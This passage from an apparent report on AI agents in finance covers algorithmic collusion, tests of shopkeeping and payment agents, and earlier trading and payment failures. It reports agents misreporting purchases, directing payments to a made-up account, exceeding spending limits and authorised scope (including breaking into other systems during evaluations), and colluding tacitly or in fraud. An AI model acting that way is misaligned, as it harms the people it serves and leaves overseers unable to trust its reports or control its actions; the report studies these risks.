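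Suppose two trading algorithms can buy an asset priced at 88 that both correctly value at 100, and each unit bought raises the price for both by 1. If they compete, each buys 4 units, the price rises to 96, and each earns 4 × 4 = 16. If each buys only 3, the price rises to 94 and each earns 3 × 6 = 18. One could then cheat and earn 20.25 by buying 4.5 while the other still buys 3. But if the other responds by buying 4 in every later round, the one that cheated goes back to earning 16. Compared with continuing to buy 3, it gains 2.25 once and loses 2 in every later round. Algorithms that remember their rival's last move can learn from experience that cheating is less profitable over time.

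Collusion does harm in this example because the price stops at 94 instead of 96, so sellers get less and the price reflects less of what the two algorithms know. The market does not crash, and a person watching either algorithm would see small, orderly and profitable trades. Collusion would make the agents' actions more alike, and so raise Gong's measure of correlation, without any error or panic.

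Collusion can also be explicit. Fu and colleagues cite work by Ren and co-authors (2026) on language-model agents that cooperate in financial fraud on social platforms. Unlike tacit collusion, such fraud can leave messages for an investigator to find.

### Where the results conflict

The experiments measure different things because other participants matter to the agent for a different reason in each one:

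| Behaviour | Why the others matter | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running on a bank or fund | Their withdrawals reduce what is left | A sound institution fails |
| Imitating earlier traders | Their trades reveal what they know | The price sticks at the wrong level |
| Following a price trend | Their forecasts set the price | A bubble forms and bursts |
| Tacit collusion | They can retaliate | The price reveals too little |

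A model that never imitates traders may still run on a bank, because the payoffs differ. In Hansen and Lee's market, the payoff depends on the asset's true value, so an agent can do fairly well while ignoring the crowd. In FRAIL, an agent that ignores a run may lose part of its deposit.

The findings on bubbles conflict more clearly. Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice could mean fewer bubbles caused by herding, while Saxena and colleagues found bubbles in about half of their mixed markets. The task explains part of the difference, because forecasting a price that depends on other forecasts rewards attention to the trend. Changes in the models may also contribute. Explanations from Hansen and Lee's older models seldom mentioned earlier trades, whereas Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning included the other agents' forecasts. A FRAIL depositor using Claude Sonnet 5 cited the amount that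 others had committed as a reason to stay. If newer models generally pay more attention to other participants, the older evidence of independence is a poor guide to how they will trade. Repeating the herding experiment with current models would test this directly.

All these games are far simpler than real markets, and none of the agents could lose real money. Hansen and Lee told their models that each unit of profit was worth nothing, and then that it was worth a million pounds, and the decisions hardly changed. This suggests that larger stated stakes would not change the results much, but the models may not have treated the amounts as stakes at all.

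Wording and settings had larger effects. Swapping two colours ruined one model's trading, and telling agents that herding was optimal made some that had never herded do so often. In Saxena and colleagues' market, Qwen3-14B produced bubbles with its reasoning mode on and none with it off. A bank that tests an agent under one set of instructions therefore learns little about how the same model will behave under a competitor's instructions.

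None of the simulated agents needed a person's approval to act, so the experiments do not test the slow human step at the centre of the hypothesis. In FRAIL, that step could make a run less or more likely, depending on which actions needed approval. If people had to approve every withdrawal, depositors would have more time to organise a coalition. But if agents could withdraw freely and needed approval only to lock money in, the promises would come too late to prevent the withdrawals. A company could easily end up with the second arrangement, because it might treat moving its deposit to a safer bank as routine but leave the treasurer to decide whether to give up the right to move it.

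## Tests of agents that handle money and of the people who check them

In a November 2026 test, the best AI agents passed 79 of 80 payment tasks, while another model paid the same seller twice every time the seller asked. Much less evidence exists about the people whose job is to catch such mistakes.

### A shop run by Claude

In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic let an agent based on its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff. It lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to people who pressed for them, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

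Correcting the agent did not always help. An employee questioned its 25% staff discount because 99% of its customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. People who review an agent's work only afterwards rely on such corrections to last.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared by December 2025. The agent now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, but Anthropic had changed much else too. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and Anthropic had instructed it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which the company counts among the most effective changes. Staff had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models. The agent still could not pay suppliers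 itself and had to ask a person before each purchase. Anthropic does not report how many purchases those people refused.

In the second phase, Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive" built on the same model as the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of this supervisor, which had many of the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper.

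In one case, both agents were ready to agree a price for onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the argument that a human reviewer can catch mistakes that a second copy of the same model would repeat.

### Larger budgets and busier agents

Anthropic's partner in the project, the AI company Andon Labs, then gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. Less than two weeks after the shop opened in April 2026, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported problems with staff schedules and large unnecessary orders. After five months, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), just over $60,000 of the budget remained. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI alone had cost about the same. Luna was charging $48 for a book that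 normally sells for $25.

New shops often lose money, and Andon Labs had no comparable shop under a human manager, so these figures do not show that Luna did worse than a person would have. But Andon Labs did have to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, is more positive about the simpler vending business. He said he doubted humans could do much better, but gave no figures (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

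The same article describes another of the company's agents, which had to buy supplies for a conference. When dozens of requests came in at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the event. Someone who checked only the agent's notes would have found nothing wrong, so a reviewer needs evidence that the agent did not write, such as a bank statement or a delivery note.

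### Agents that trade with each other

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market with agents on both sides. A customer's agent might search for a Mexican restaurant that serves particular dishes and has free parking, exchange messages with agents for fictional restaurants, and pay for an order. The leading models came close to the best possible outcome only when the search worked ideally, and performance fell sharply as the market grew.

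All the models also strongly favoured the first offer, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. If real shopping agents have the same bias, a business whose staff approve each offer will lose sales to one whose agent answers immediately. Competition could then push businesses to drop human approval even where it prevents costly mistakes. This is only an inference from a simulation with 2025 models, and a market could weaken the bias by requiring agents to collect several offers before choosing.

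In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals without human approval, worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants generally considered the deals fair.

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Like the treasury agent's duplicate payments, this purchase would pass any check on budget, seller or price. The employee had not mentioned his snowboard in an interview of less than ten minutes, so the agent lacked that information.

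### Paying for the same thing twice

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) is the test most like the treasury agent's work. It gave 12 models 80 tasks each in which an agent buys financial data from simulated sellers, using real but tiny payments over x402. Some sellers charge more than their listed price or ask for a second payment for something the agent has already bought. A program compares the settled payments with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the agent's expense report.

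The models failed in 175 of 960 runs, for these main reasons:

| Main reason for failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Paid twice | 55 |
| Paid more than the listed price | 55 |
| Gave a wrong final answer | 25 |
| Relied on unsupported evidence or misreported a delivery | 12 |
| Used an expired quote or unapproved seller | 10 |
| Filed an incorrect expense report | 10 |
| Did not finish | 8 |

Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Other current models did far worse. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers or similar traps, while GPT-6 Luna, from the same company, passed two. A company therefore cannot judge a payment agent by its supplier or by how well the supplier's best model performs.

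Across all models, 52 of 108 requests for a second payment succeeded, but individual models tended to pay either every time or never. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again all nine times, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times. If each model had paid at random about half the time, the chance of a given model paying all nine times would have been about 1 in 700.

This is some of the most direct evidence for the correlated failure in the treasury example. If a thousand companies used a model that almost always pays on a second request, one batch of confusing reminders could lead most of them to pay twice. But the sellers in the test were dishonest, whereas the treasury agent misreads an honest reminder. A company's software might also compare each bill with earlier payments before paying it.

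One task shows why total spending is a poor guide to whether an agent behaved correctly. Two agents had each made 12 purchases at $0.001 when a seller asked for a second payment for a company filing. Opus 5.5 refused and bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010, which brought its total to $0.022. Sonnet 5.5 paid the extra $0.001 and failed the task, although it spent only $0.013 in total. Paying twice for a 10,000-euro invoice would cost an extra 10,000 euros.

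An agent can also waste money on a correct payment. In a separate set of research tasks, two models bought identical price data for $0.0075. GLM 5.3 used it in an answer that earned 87 points out of 100, while GPT-6 Luna's answer earned none. Checks on recipients and amounts would not distinguish the two purchases.

Even a model that made no payment errors in 80 tasks could have a true error rate of up to about 3.7% per task, at 95% confidence. It would need to complete about 600 tasks without an error to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 200. Chen and colleagues ran each task only once per model. They also work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway that connected the models to the test, so an independent replication would be valuable.

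Agents have also made much larger mistakes outside tests. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320, and the agent sent all of its roughly 52 million crypto tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. A human reviewer would probably have stopped that payment immediately, but a duplicate payment of an ordinary bill is much harder to spot.

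Most of the AI models that researchers tested could exceed their spending limits, according to BTC-ECHO's report on Barr's November 2026 speech. The earlier estimate that the treasury agent could send out 10.2 million euros overnight assumed that the agent would stay within its limit of 10,000 euros per payment. Anadolu Agency and the evaluation group METR reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also exceeded their authorised scope during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026 and broke into other companies' systems. This is indirect evidence for finance because the evaluators had given the agents hacking tasks rather than payments to make.

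### What people notice

Infobae reported that Barr wants banks to verify a customer's consent for each specific action an agent takes. The protection this would give depends partly on whether customers notice when an action is wrong. None of the trials above measured how often human reviewers caught an agent's errors, how often they overrode a correct decision, or how their performance changed under time pressure.

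Project Deal comes closest to testing both the agents and the people who check them, because Anthropic also tested whether people could tell a good agent from a weaker one. Anthropic ran one real market and three simulated ones. In two of the four, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences were sizeable.

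Participants barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and of Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this favourable to Opus would occur about one time in six.

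The participants saw their results from all four markets before ranking them, an advantage that a payment reviewer usually lacks. But they were not looking for errors with a known right answer. Someone could reasonably prefer the Haiku results because they included a bicycle he wanted, even at a worse price. The experiment therefore shows that people can be satisfied with an agent that costs them money, but it does not measure how often they would catch a duplicate invoice.

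A useful way to test payment reviewers is to plant known errors among ordinary payments, count both the errors they stop and the good payments they stop by mistake, and then repeat the exercise with less time per payment. Both counts are needed because a reviewer who rejects every payment catches every error.

### What a catch rate means

Suppose an agent makes an error in 1 of every 200 payments and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. These rates are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic. The number of errors that get through is

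undetected errors = payments × error rate × (1 − catch rate).

For 10,000 payments, this is 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.4 = 20. The agent makes 50 errors, and the reviewers stop 30 of them.

If the reviewers also reject 1% of the correct payments, that adds about 100 correct payments to the 30 bad ones they reject. More than three-quarters of the rejected payments are therefore correct. Their managers may conclude that the review is too strict, although it catches most of the errors.

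Workload matters here too, as in the overloaded approval queue described earlier. At 20 seconds a payment, 10,000 payments take about 56 hours to review, and a reviewer meets an error about once every 67 minutes. That is longer than the half-hour attention limit that Bainbridge reported, although approving payments is more active work than watching a dial. If time pressure or boredom cut the catch rate from 60% to 40%, undetected errors would rise from 20 to 30.

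A better agent would make errors rarer still, and reviewers might check less carefully as a result. This can still be an improvement. If the agent made 1 error in 2,000 payments, 10,000 payments would contain five errors. Even if the reviewers caught none of them, fewer errors would get through than before.

All of this assumes that the errors are independent and that each has a 60% chance of being caught. On average 20 errors then get through, and the number is usually between 11 and 29. Now suppose that all 50 errors are duplicate payments caused by the same new reminder layout. Reviewers will either recognise the reminders and stop all 50 payments, or mistake them for bills and let all 50 through. If they recognise 60% of such faults, the average is still 20 undetected errors, but each fault lets through either 0 or 50.

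The faults may also be much rarer and larger. This table compares three patterns over 100 batches of 10,000 payments, all with the same error rate and catch rate:

| Pattern of errors | Average undetected per batch | Likely worst batch |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 unrelated errors in each batch | 20 | About 32 |
| 50 errors with one cause in each batch | 20 | 50 |
| 5,000 errors with one cause in a single batch, none in the other 99 | 20 | 5,000 if reviewers miss the cause |

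If each payment is 1,000 euros, the wrong payments that get through average 20,000 euros per batch in all three cases. A company could set aside enough cash to cover that average and still be unable to cover the 5 million euros in the last row. The loss would be more dangerous if other companies' agents misread the same reminders that night, because their reviewers might make the same mistake.

A second reviewer helps much less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If the first reviewer misses 20 errors and the second independently catches 60% of them, 8 remain undetected. But if both mistake the new reminders for bills, the second catches none of those errors. A bank could measure this by giving two reviewers the same planted errors and checking whether they miss the same ones.

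A common cause can also make errors easier to find, as with the random samples described earlier. If each duplicate really had an independent 60% chance of being caught, the chance of missing the first five would be about 1%. Once reviewers caught one, they could search for the rest.

*ActWithin* (2026) takes another approach and proposes a bound on the total money at risk from wrong payments in a delegated batch. The bound depends on assumptions about enforcement and available information, and the evaluation used simulated amounts and test funds.

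## Case reports: what earlier trading failures show

Programs were placing orders on exchanges long before language-model agents existed, so trading has a longer record of accidents than agent payments do. Four of the best-documented accidents happened in 2007, 2010, 2012 and 2022, and in all of them people had the authority to stop trading. Investigators seldom write about errors that somebody caught in time, so these cases are evidence of how such failures unfold, but not of how common they are.

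### August 2007: similar funds sell together

A market-neutral fund buys shares that its model ranks as cheap. It also shorts an equal value of shares that the model ranks as expensive, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later. If the whole market falls, gains on the short positions should roughly offset losses on the shares the fund owns. Yet by mid-August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable funds of this kind were down 5% to 30% for the month.

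Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same family. Each day it buys the previous day's worst-performing US shares and sells short the best. Its losses began while the market was still rising:

| August 2007 | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 index |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.42% |
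| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

In 2006 the strategy's daily returns had a standard deviation of about 0.5%, so a loss of 6.85% in three days was far outside its usual range. Many real funds traded with borrowed money, which multiplied their losses.

In Khandani and Lo's explanation, one or more large funds closed their positions quickly, perhaps because they needed cash after losses on mortgage debt. Their selling pushed down the prices of the shares they owned, and buying back the shares they had sold short pushed those prices up. Every fund with a similar portfolio then lost money on both sides. Some of these funds cut their own positions by making the same trades, which moved prices further against the rest.

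The managers saw losses that were practically impossible by their own statistics. Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Cutting risk was understandable but expensive. Suppose a fund held positions worth five times its investors' money and earned the simulated returns. From Tuesday to Friday it would have lost about 5% of that money if it had done nothing, and about 19% if it had halved its positions on Thursday evening and missed half the rebound. Nobody could have known on Thursday that prices would recover the next day, and a fund facing demands from its lenders had to cut its positions.

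In this account, the losses stopped because the selling ended by the close of Thursday and prices rebounded, not because of any emergency measure. Khandani and Lo suspect that prices recovered quickly because the funds held exchange-traded shares, whose prices everyone could see.

Khandani and Lo (2008) studied the episode again in a second paper, using records of individual trades. They found signs of two bursts of selling, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August 2007 and from the opening of trading until 1 p.m. on 6 August. From 8 August, firms that normally profit by buying what others are eager to sell seem to have withdrawn money from the market. Brunnermeier expects human traders to withdraw like this when they cannot understand the sellers, but Khandani and Lo think that some of those who left were fast, automated hedge funds.

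The case illustrates herding through shared methods, without any communication between the funds. It also shows propagation, because the first sellers' trades caused losses elsewhere. A search for faulty software might have found nothing, since Khandani and Lo don't believe the funds' algorithms had broken down. However, the evidence is indirect, and they call their hypotheses speculative. They cannot tell whether the first sellers were forced to sell or chose to.

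A comparison with 1998 supports the idea that too many funds had crowded into similar trades. In August of that year, when Russia's default caused heavy losses at bond funds, the same simulated strategy showed little distress. By 2007, many more funds with much more money were using this kind of strategy. Each fund had little reason to hold back, because if all the others had agreed to borrow less, it could have improved its returns by breaking the agreement.

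### 6 May 2010: the Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large investor used an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index. The contracts were worth $4.1 billion, and the investor sold them to protect shares it already owned, according to Professional Adviser's *'Flash crash' started by single trade of index futures*. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

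High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and passed them on, often to one another. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts, but their net holdings never exceeded about 3,000 to 4,000, according to the official findings quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Their trading raised the volume, so the selling program sped up. For example, if 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then doubled the volume to 40,000 by passing the same contracts around, it would sell 3,600, even though no new buyer had arrived.

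Shortly before 2:45:28 p.m. in New York, the futures price fell by 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange operator CME Group, said that the exchange's system then automatically paused trading for five seconds. The price stopped falling and later rose.

The share market had no such mechanism and kept falling. Many participants withdrew, and some securities traded at what Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* calls "absurd" prices. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points within minutes before largely recovering. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* mentions a firm, evidently the same large investor, that only sold from 2:32 to 2:51. If so, its program kept selling for more than five minutes after the pause.

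The CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the joint report of the US futures and securities regulators, treated the large sale as the starting point and described two crises, one in the futures and one in individual shares. CME Group argued that its markets had functioned properly, and the sale was only about 1.3% of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day. But volume overstates how much the market could absorb, because it counts a contract every time it changes hands. The sale was about twenty times the 3,000 to 4,000 contracts that fast traders were willing to hold.

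How much fast traders were to blame is also disputed. In a survey cited in the slides for a study by Kirilenko and co-authors, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers blamed overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. The study, *The Flash Crash*, used records that identify who made each trade and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. It found that they behaved much as they had on the previous three days. Selling by long-term investors briefly overwhelmed buying by others, and the traders who eventually held the contracts demanded a very large discount. In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that this contributed to the crash.

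These accounts are partly compatible. Fast traders could have traded as usual and still made the fall worse, because the selling program treated their trades as a sign that the market could absorb more selling.

There is reasonable evidence that the pause helped. Futures and share prices had been falling almost in step, and they diverged when only futures trading paused. But this was a single event, buyers might have arrived anyway, and the claim that the pause helped comes from CME Group, which designed the mechanism.

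### 1 August 2012: Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012 it began updating the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician failed to update one of the eight servers. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

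Power Peg had originally kept count of the shares it had traded so that it would stop once an order was complete. Knight moved this counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the function. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the sequence on the day, which Knight neither admitted nor denied:

- **From 8:01 a.m.** An internal system sent staff 97 automated e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not generally review messages of this type, and nobody acted on them.
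- **9:30 a.m.** The market opened. The eighth server began to fill customers' orders again and again. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account but could not quickly tell where it came from.
- **During the next 45 minutes.** Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too.

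Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes, although the SEC's order doesn't explain how. By then, 212 small customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight had accidentally bought shares worth about $3.5 billion and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

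The fault resembles the treasury agent's duplicate payments. Each small order looked normal, but the router sent it after the customer's order was complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information.

Knight's staff had the authority to disconnect the router, but no written procedure for deciding when to. Their main monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits or raise an alarm when a position exceeded them, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the unwanted positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about one second.

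Knight was the only firm whose software failed, but the failure affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some investors got worse prices and others got better ones.

### 2 May 2022: Citigroup

A trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell European shares worth $58 million. At 8:54 a.m. on a UK public holiday, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

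The trader checked the size in a field that normally multiplies the units by their price. The price feed was down, and the system substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode all the others at once. A final window gave the remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

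The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to the order:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Order as entered | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | $248bn |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | $7bn |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | $163bn |
| Still free to trade | $24.6bn |
| Actually sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4bn |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order, while the trader's own confirmations stopped none of it. The trading program also limited the damage because it was designed to spread the sales over the whole day. If it had sold as fast as Knight's router, much more of the remaining $24.6 billion could have reached the market.

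The desk that normally monitored such orders was on leave and had handed monitoring over to another desk at 8:48. The covering desk received 284 alerts about very large orders within six seconds and did not escalate them. Its staff were calling colleagues and reading newswires to find out why European shares were falling. A second monitoring team, whose system filtered out most of the alerts, e-mailed about the problem at 9:31.

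The trader had found the error long before that e-mail. At 9:07, a separate risk system showed a rapidly growing short position in European shares, when the trader expected a long position of about $1.1 billion. The trader tried several times to cancel the order and succeeded at 9:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares outside the UK briefly fell by just over 4% from its previous close. The two regulators later fined the firm a total of about £62 million.

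Human review failed when the trader looked at the order screen but worked when the trader looked at the risk system. This was partly because a fault made the order screen display the expected number, while the risk system drew on the trades themselves. Citigroup's New York desk had used a better control since 2013, a hard block on the total value of an order, but the London desk had no such block.

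### How the four cases compare

| Case | Cause | Speed | Human role | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | Probably a rapid sale by one or more large funds | Three days of heavy losses | Managers cut their positions, which added to the selling | Other funds with similar holdings, through share prices |
| Flash Crash | A large automated sale that ignored price; other causes disputed | Minutes | An investor chose the program; many traders withdrew | From futures to individual shares |
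| Knight Capital | Old code left on one server | About 45 minutes | Staff missed the e-mails and made the fault worse | Prices of dozens of shares |
| Citigroup | A number typed into the wrong field | About 14 minutes | The trader made the error, overrode warnings, then cancelled | Several European share indices, for a few minutes |

The failures at Knight and Citigroup fit the hypothesis's description of fast operations with slow checks. They give weaker support to the strong reading, that partial automation is the most dangerous state. Both firms lacked an ordinary automatic limit, which they could have added without removing people or automating anything else. Fully automated trading without that limit would have been no safer.

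The events of 2007 are the closest match to the concern about model monoculture, although the funds shared methods and holdings rather than a supplier. The funds didn't know how crowded their strategy was until they tried to exit it. These events suggest that regulators should look for agents that would make the same trades or payments under stress, which a list of AI suppliers cannot show.

A firm that tested its agents only on ordinary days could also miss a danger like that of 6 May 2010. The fast traders behaved as they normally did, but this became harmful in combination with one badly designed selling program. Similarly, in the simulated markets of Saxena and colleagues, models that were calm alone joined bubbles when mixed with other models.

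### Where AI agents differ

All these programs followed rules that people had written. Power Peg kept buying because nothing in its code made it stop, and no rule in Citigroup's London order system treated $444 billion as an absurd total. A language model might have noticed either mistake, since it can compare an instruction with what is plausible. But some of the models that Chen, Hsieh and Fu tested paid the same seller twice every time they were asked, so a firm can't rely on an agent to notice. An agent can also make mistakes that no programmer wrote into it, and these may not recur when an engineer repeats the same input.

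Investigators would probably find an agent's failure harder to explain than earlier trading failures. For the Flash Crash, US regulators analysed data on more than 19 billion traded shares and the best quotes for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). At Knight, they could trace the loss to one server and a change made seven years earlier. Equally complete records of an agent's payments would show what it did but not necessarily why. To test an explanation, investigators would need the exact version of the model, its instructions and everything it had read, and the supplier might have withdrawn that version by then. They would also need access to the records. Khandani and Lo never saw the funds' positions, and the cause of the 2007 losses remains a hypothesis, although the programs involved were much simpler than a language model.

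The damage in these cases was limited partly because the firms were trading listed shares. Knight lost about 7% of the positions it had built up by accident, and Citigroup lost about 3% of what it sold. Both firms received something of value in each trade, and other investors had a reason to buy when prices fell too far. A company that pays the wrong account gets nothing in exchange and can lose the full amount.

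## Case reports: how errors and withdrawals spread through payments and credit

As of November 2026, AI agents have not caused any documented system-wide failure of payments or credit. People and ordinary software have caused many smaller failures, which show roughly how an agent's mistake could spread between firms. These cases differ a lot in how long the mistake could be reversed and who had the authority to reverse it.

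### One held payment in a ring of four banks

Suppose bank A owes 100 to bank B, B owes 100 to C, C owes 100 to D, and D owes 100 to A. Only A has money, and it has 100. If A pays B, B can use the money to pay C, C can pay D, and D can pay A. Payments worth 400 have then settled, and A has its 100 back. Payment specialists call this reuse of incoming money "liquidity recycling".

Now suppose that A uses an AI agent to screen outgoing payments, and the agent wrongly holds the payment to B as suspected fraud. B then has no money to pay C, so C can't pay D and D can't pay A. None of the 400 settles, even though each bank expects to receive exactly what it owes and so has a net position of zero. The banks are in gridlock, each waiting for another's money when they could all have paid.

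Payments can gridlock even when no agent makes a mistake. Davidovic and Tourpe cite a 2025 Bank for International Settlements finding that AI agents can manage liquidity and prioritise payments in gross settlement systems much as a prudent cash manager would. Such a manager often waits for incoming money before sending payments that aren't urgent. If A's agent follows this good practice and waits for D's payment before paying B, the ring stops just as it did before.

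How much a held payment blocks depends on what else the banks can draw on:

| Situation | Value settled |
|---|---|
| A pays B | 400 |
| A's agent holds the payment | 0 |
| A's agent holds the payment, but the central bank lends B 100 | 300 |
| A's agent holds the payment, but every bank started with 100 | 300 |

With a loan of 100, B can pay C and the money moves on to A, which now has 200. B repays the central bank when A releases the payment. If A has not done so by the evening, B must borrow overnight. In the last row, B needs no loan because it pays C from its own reserves. Central banks have left commercial banks with much larger reserves since the 2008 financial crisis, so a ring in which only one bank has money is now unlikely in normal times.

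Many large-payment systems also have software that looks for queued payments that offset one another. It could settle all four payments in the ring at once without using any money, but it can only work with payments that the banks have submitted. If A's agent holds the payment inside A's own systems, the software has only the other three payments to work with, and bank B is 100 short.

A's payments staff can reverse the mistake at any point in the day by releasing the money once they notice, and no one has lost anything except time. But they work at the one bank that isn't short of money. B, C and D notice that something is wrong, but neither they nor the operator of the payment system can send A's payment for it.

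In November 1985, a software fault caused a similar problem at the Bank of New York. The bank handled US government securities for dealers, paying for securities as they came in and collecting the money when it passed them on to buyers. The fault stopped it from passing them on, but securities kept arriving, so it paid out all day and collected very little. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it more than $20 billion overnight, which cost the bank about $5 million in interest. Because of the loan, the sellers were paid and the fault did not leave other institutions short of money.

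That rescue depended on the bank having enough good collateral and on officials being willing to make a very large loan the same evening. The bank was also plainly solvent, which helped. If an AI agent had been holding back payments for reasons nobody could explain, officials might have taken longer to rule out a worse problem.

### February 2025: the euro area's payment system stops

T2, the gross settlement system through which euro-area banks make their large payments, was down for much of the business day on 27 February 2025, as was the linked platform that settles securities trades. The European Central Bank attributed the outage to a hardware failure. Technicians first mistook it for a database problem, which delayed the switch to backup equipment. Some wages and welfare payments arrived late.

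None of the remedies for the ring would have helped here. Banks could not have used reserves or an intraday loan while the system that moves reserves was down. The outage was a common shock, and in this case the shared supplier was the central banks themselves.

Even so, the damage was modest, because the system processed the late payments once it was running again. The central banks had the authority and equipment to switch to the backup, but for several hours they lacked a correct diagnosis, which was also the problem at Knight Capital.

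AI agents played no part in the outage, but they could make a future one worse. A treasury agent that receives no confirmation of a payment might send it again by another route, such as an instant payment system that is still working. The first payment would then also settle once the main system restarted. An agent could do this for every bill due that day, not just the one urgent bill a person might resend. This is speculation, but a company could easily test for it by withholding confirmations from its agent and counting the repeat payments.

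### Payments sent twice, or to people who keep them

Mistaken payments are harder to correct than missed ones. The closest real case to the treasury agent's duplicate invoices occurred at Santander UK on Christmas Day 2021, when a scheduling fault repeated about 75,000 payments from some 2,000 business accounts, worth £130 million in total. Recipients included employees and suppliers with accounts at other banks.

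The second set of payments came out of Santander's own money, so its business customers did not lose out. The bank had to go through the recipients' banks to recover it. Anyone who had mistaken the extra money for a Christmas bonus and spent it could have gone overdrawn if their bank took it back. Santander could absorb the cost in the meantime, but a medium-sized company whose agent made the same mistake might not have been able to pay its wages the following month.

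Citigroup's mistake of August 2020 involved fewer recipients and far more money per recipient. The bank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August it meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent the lenders nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan three years early.

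Citigroup's software could not easily pay the interest in the way the bank wanted, so staff entered a full repayment and tried to divert the principal to an internal account. This required them to fill in three fields on the screen, but they filled in only one. The payment passed three human approvals because the person who entered it, the person who checked it and the senior manager who gave final approval all believed that one field was enough. The software showed a warning that money would leave the bank, but not the amount.

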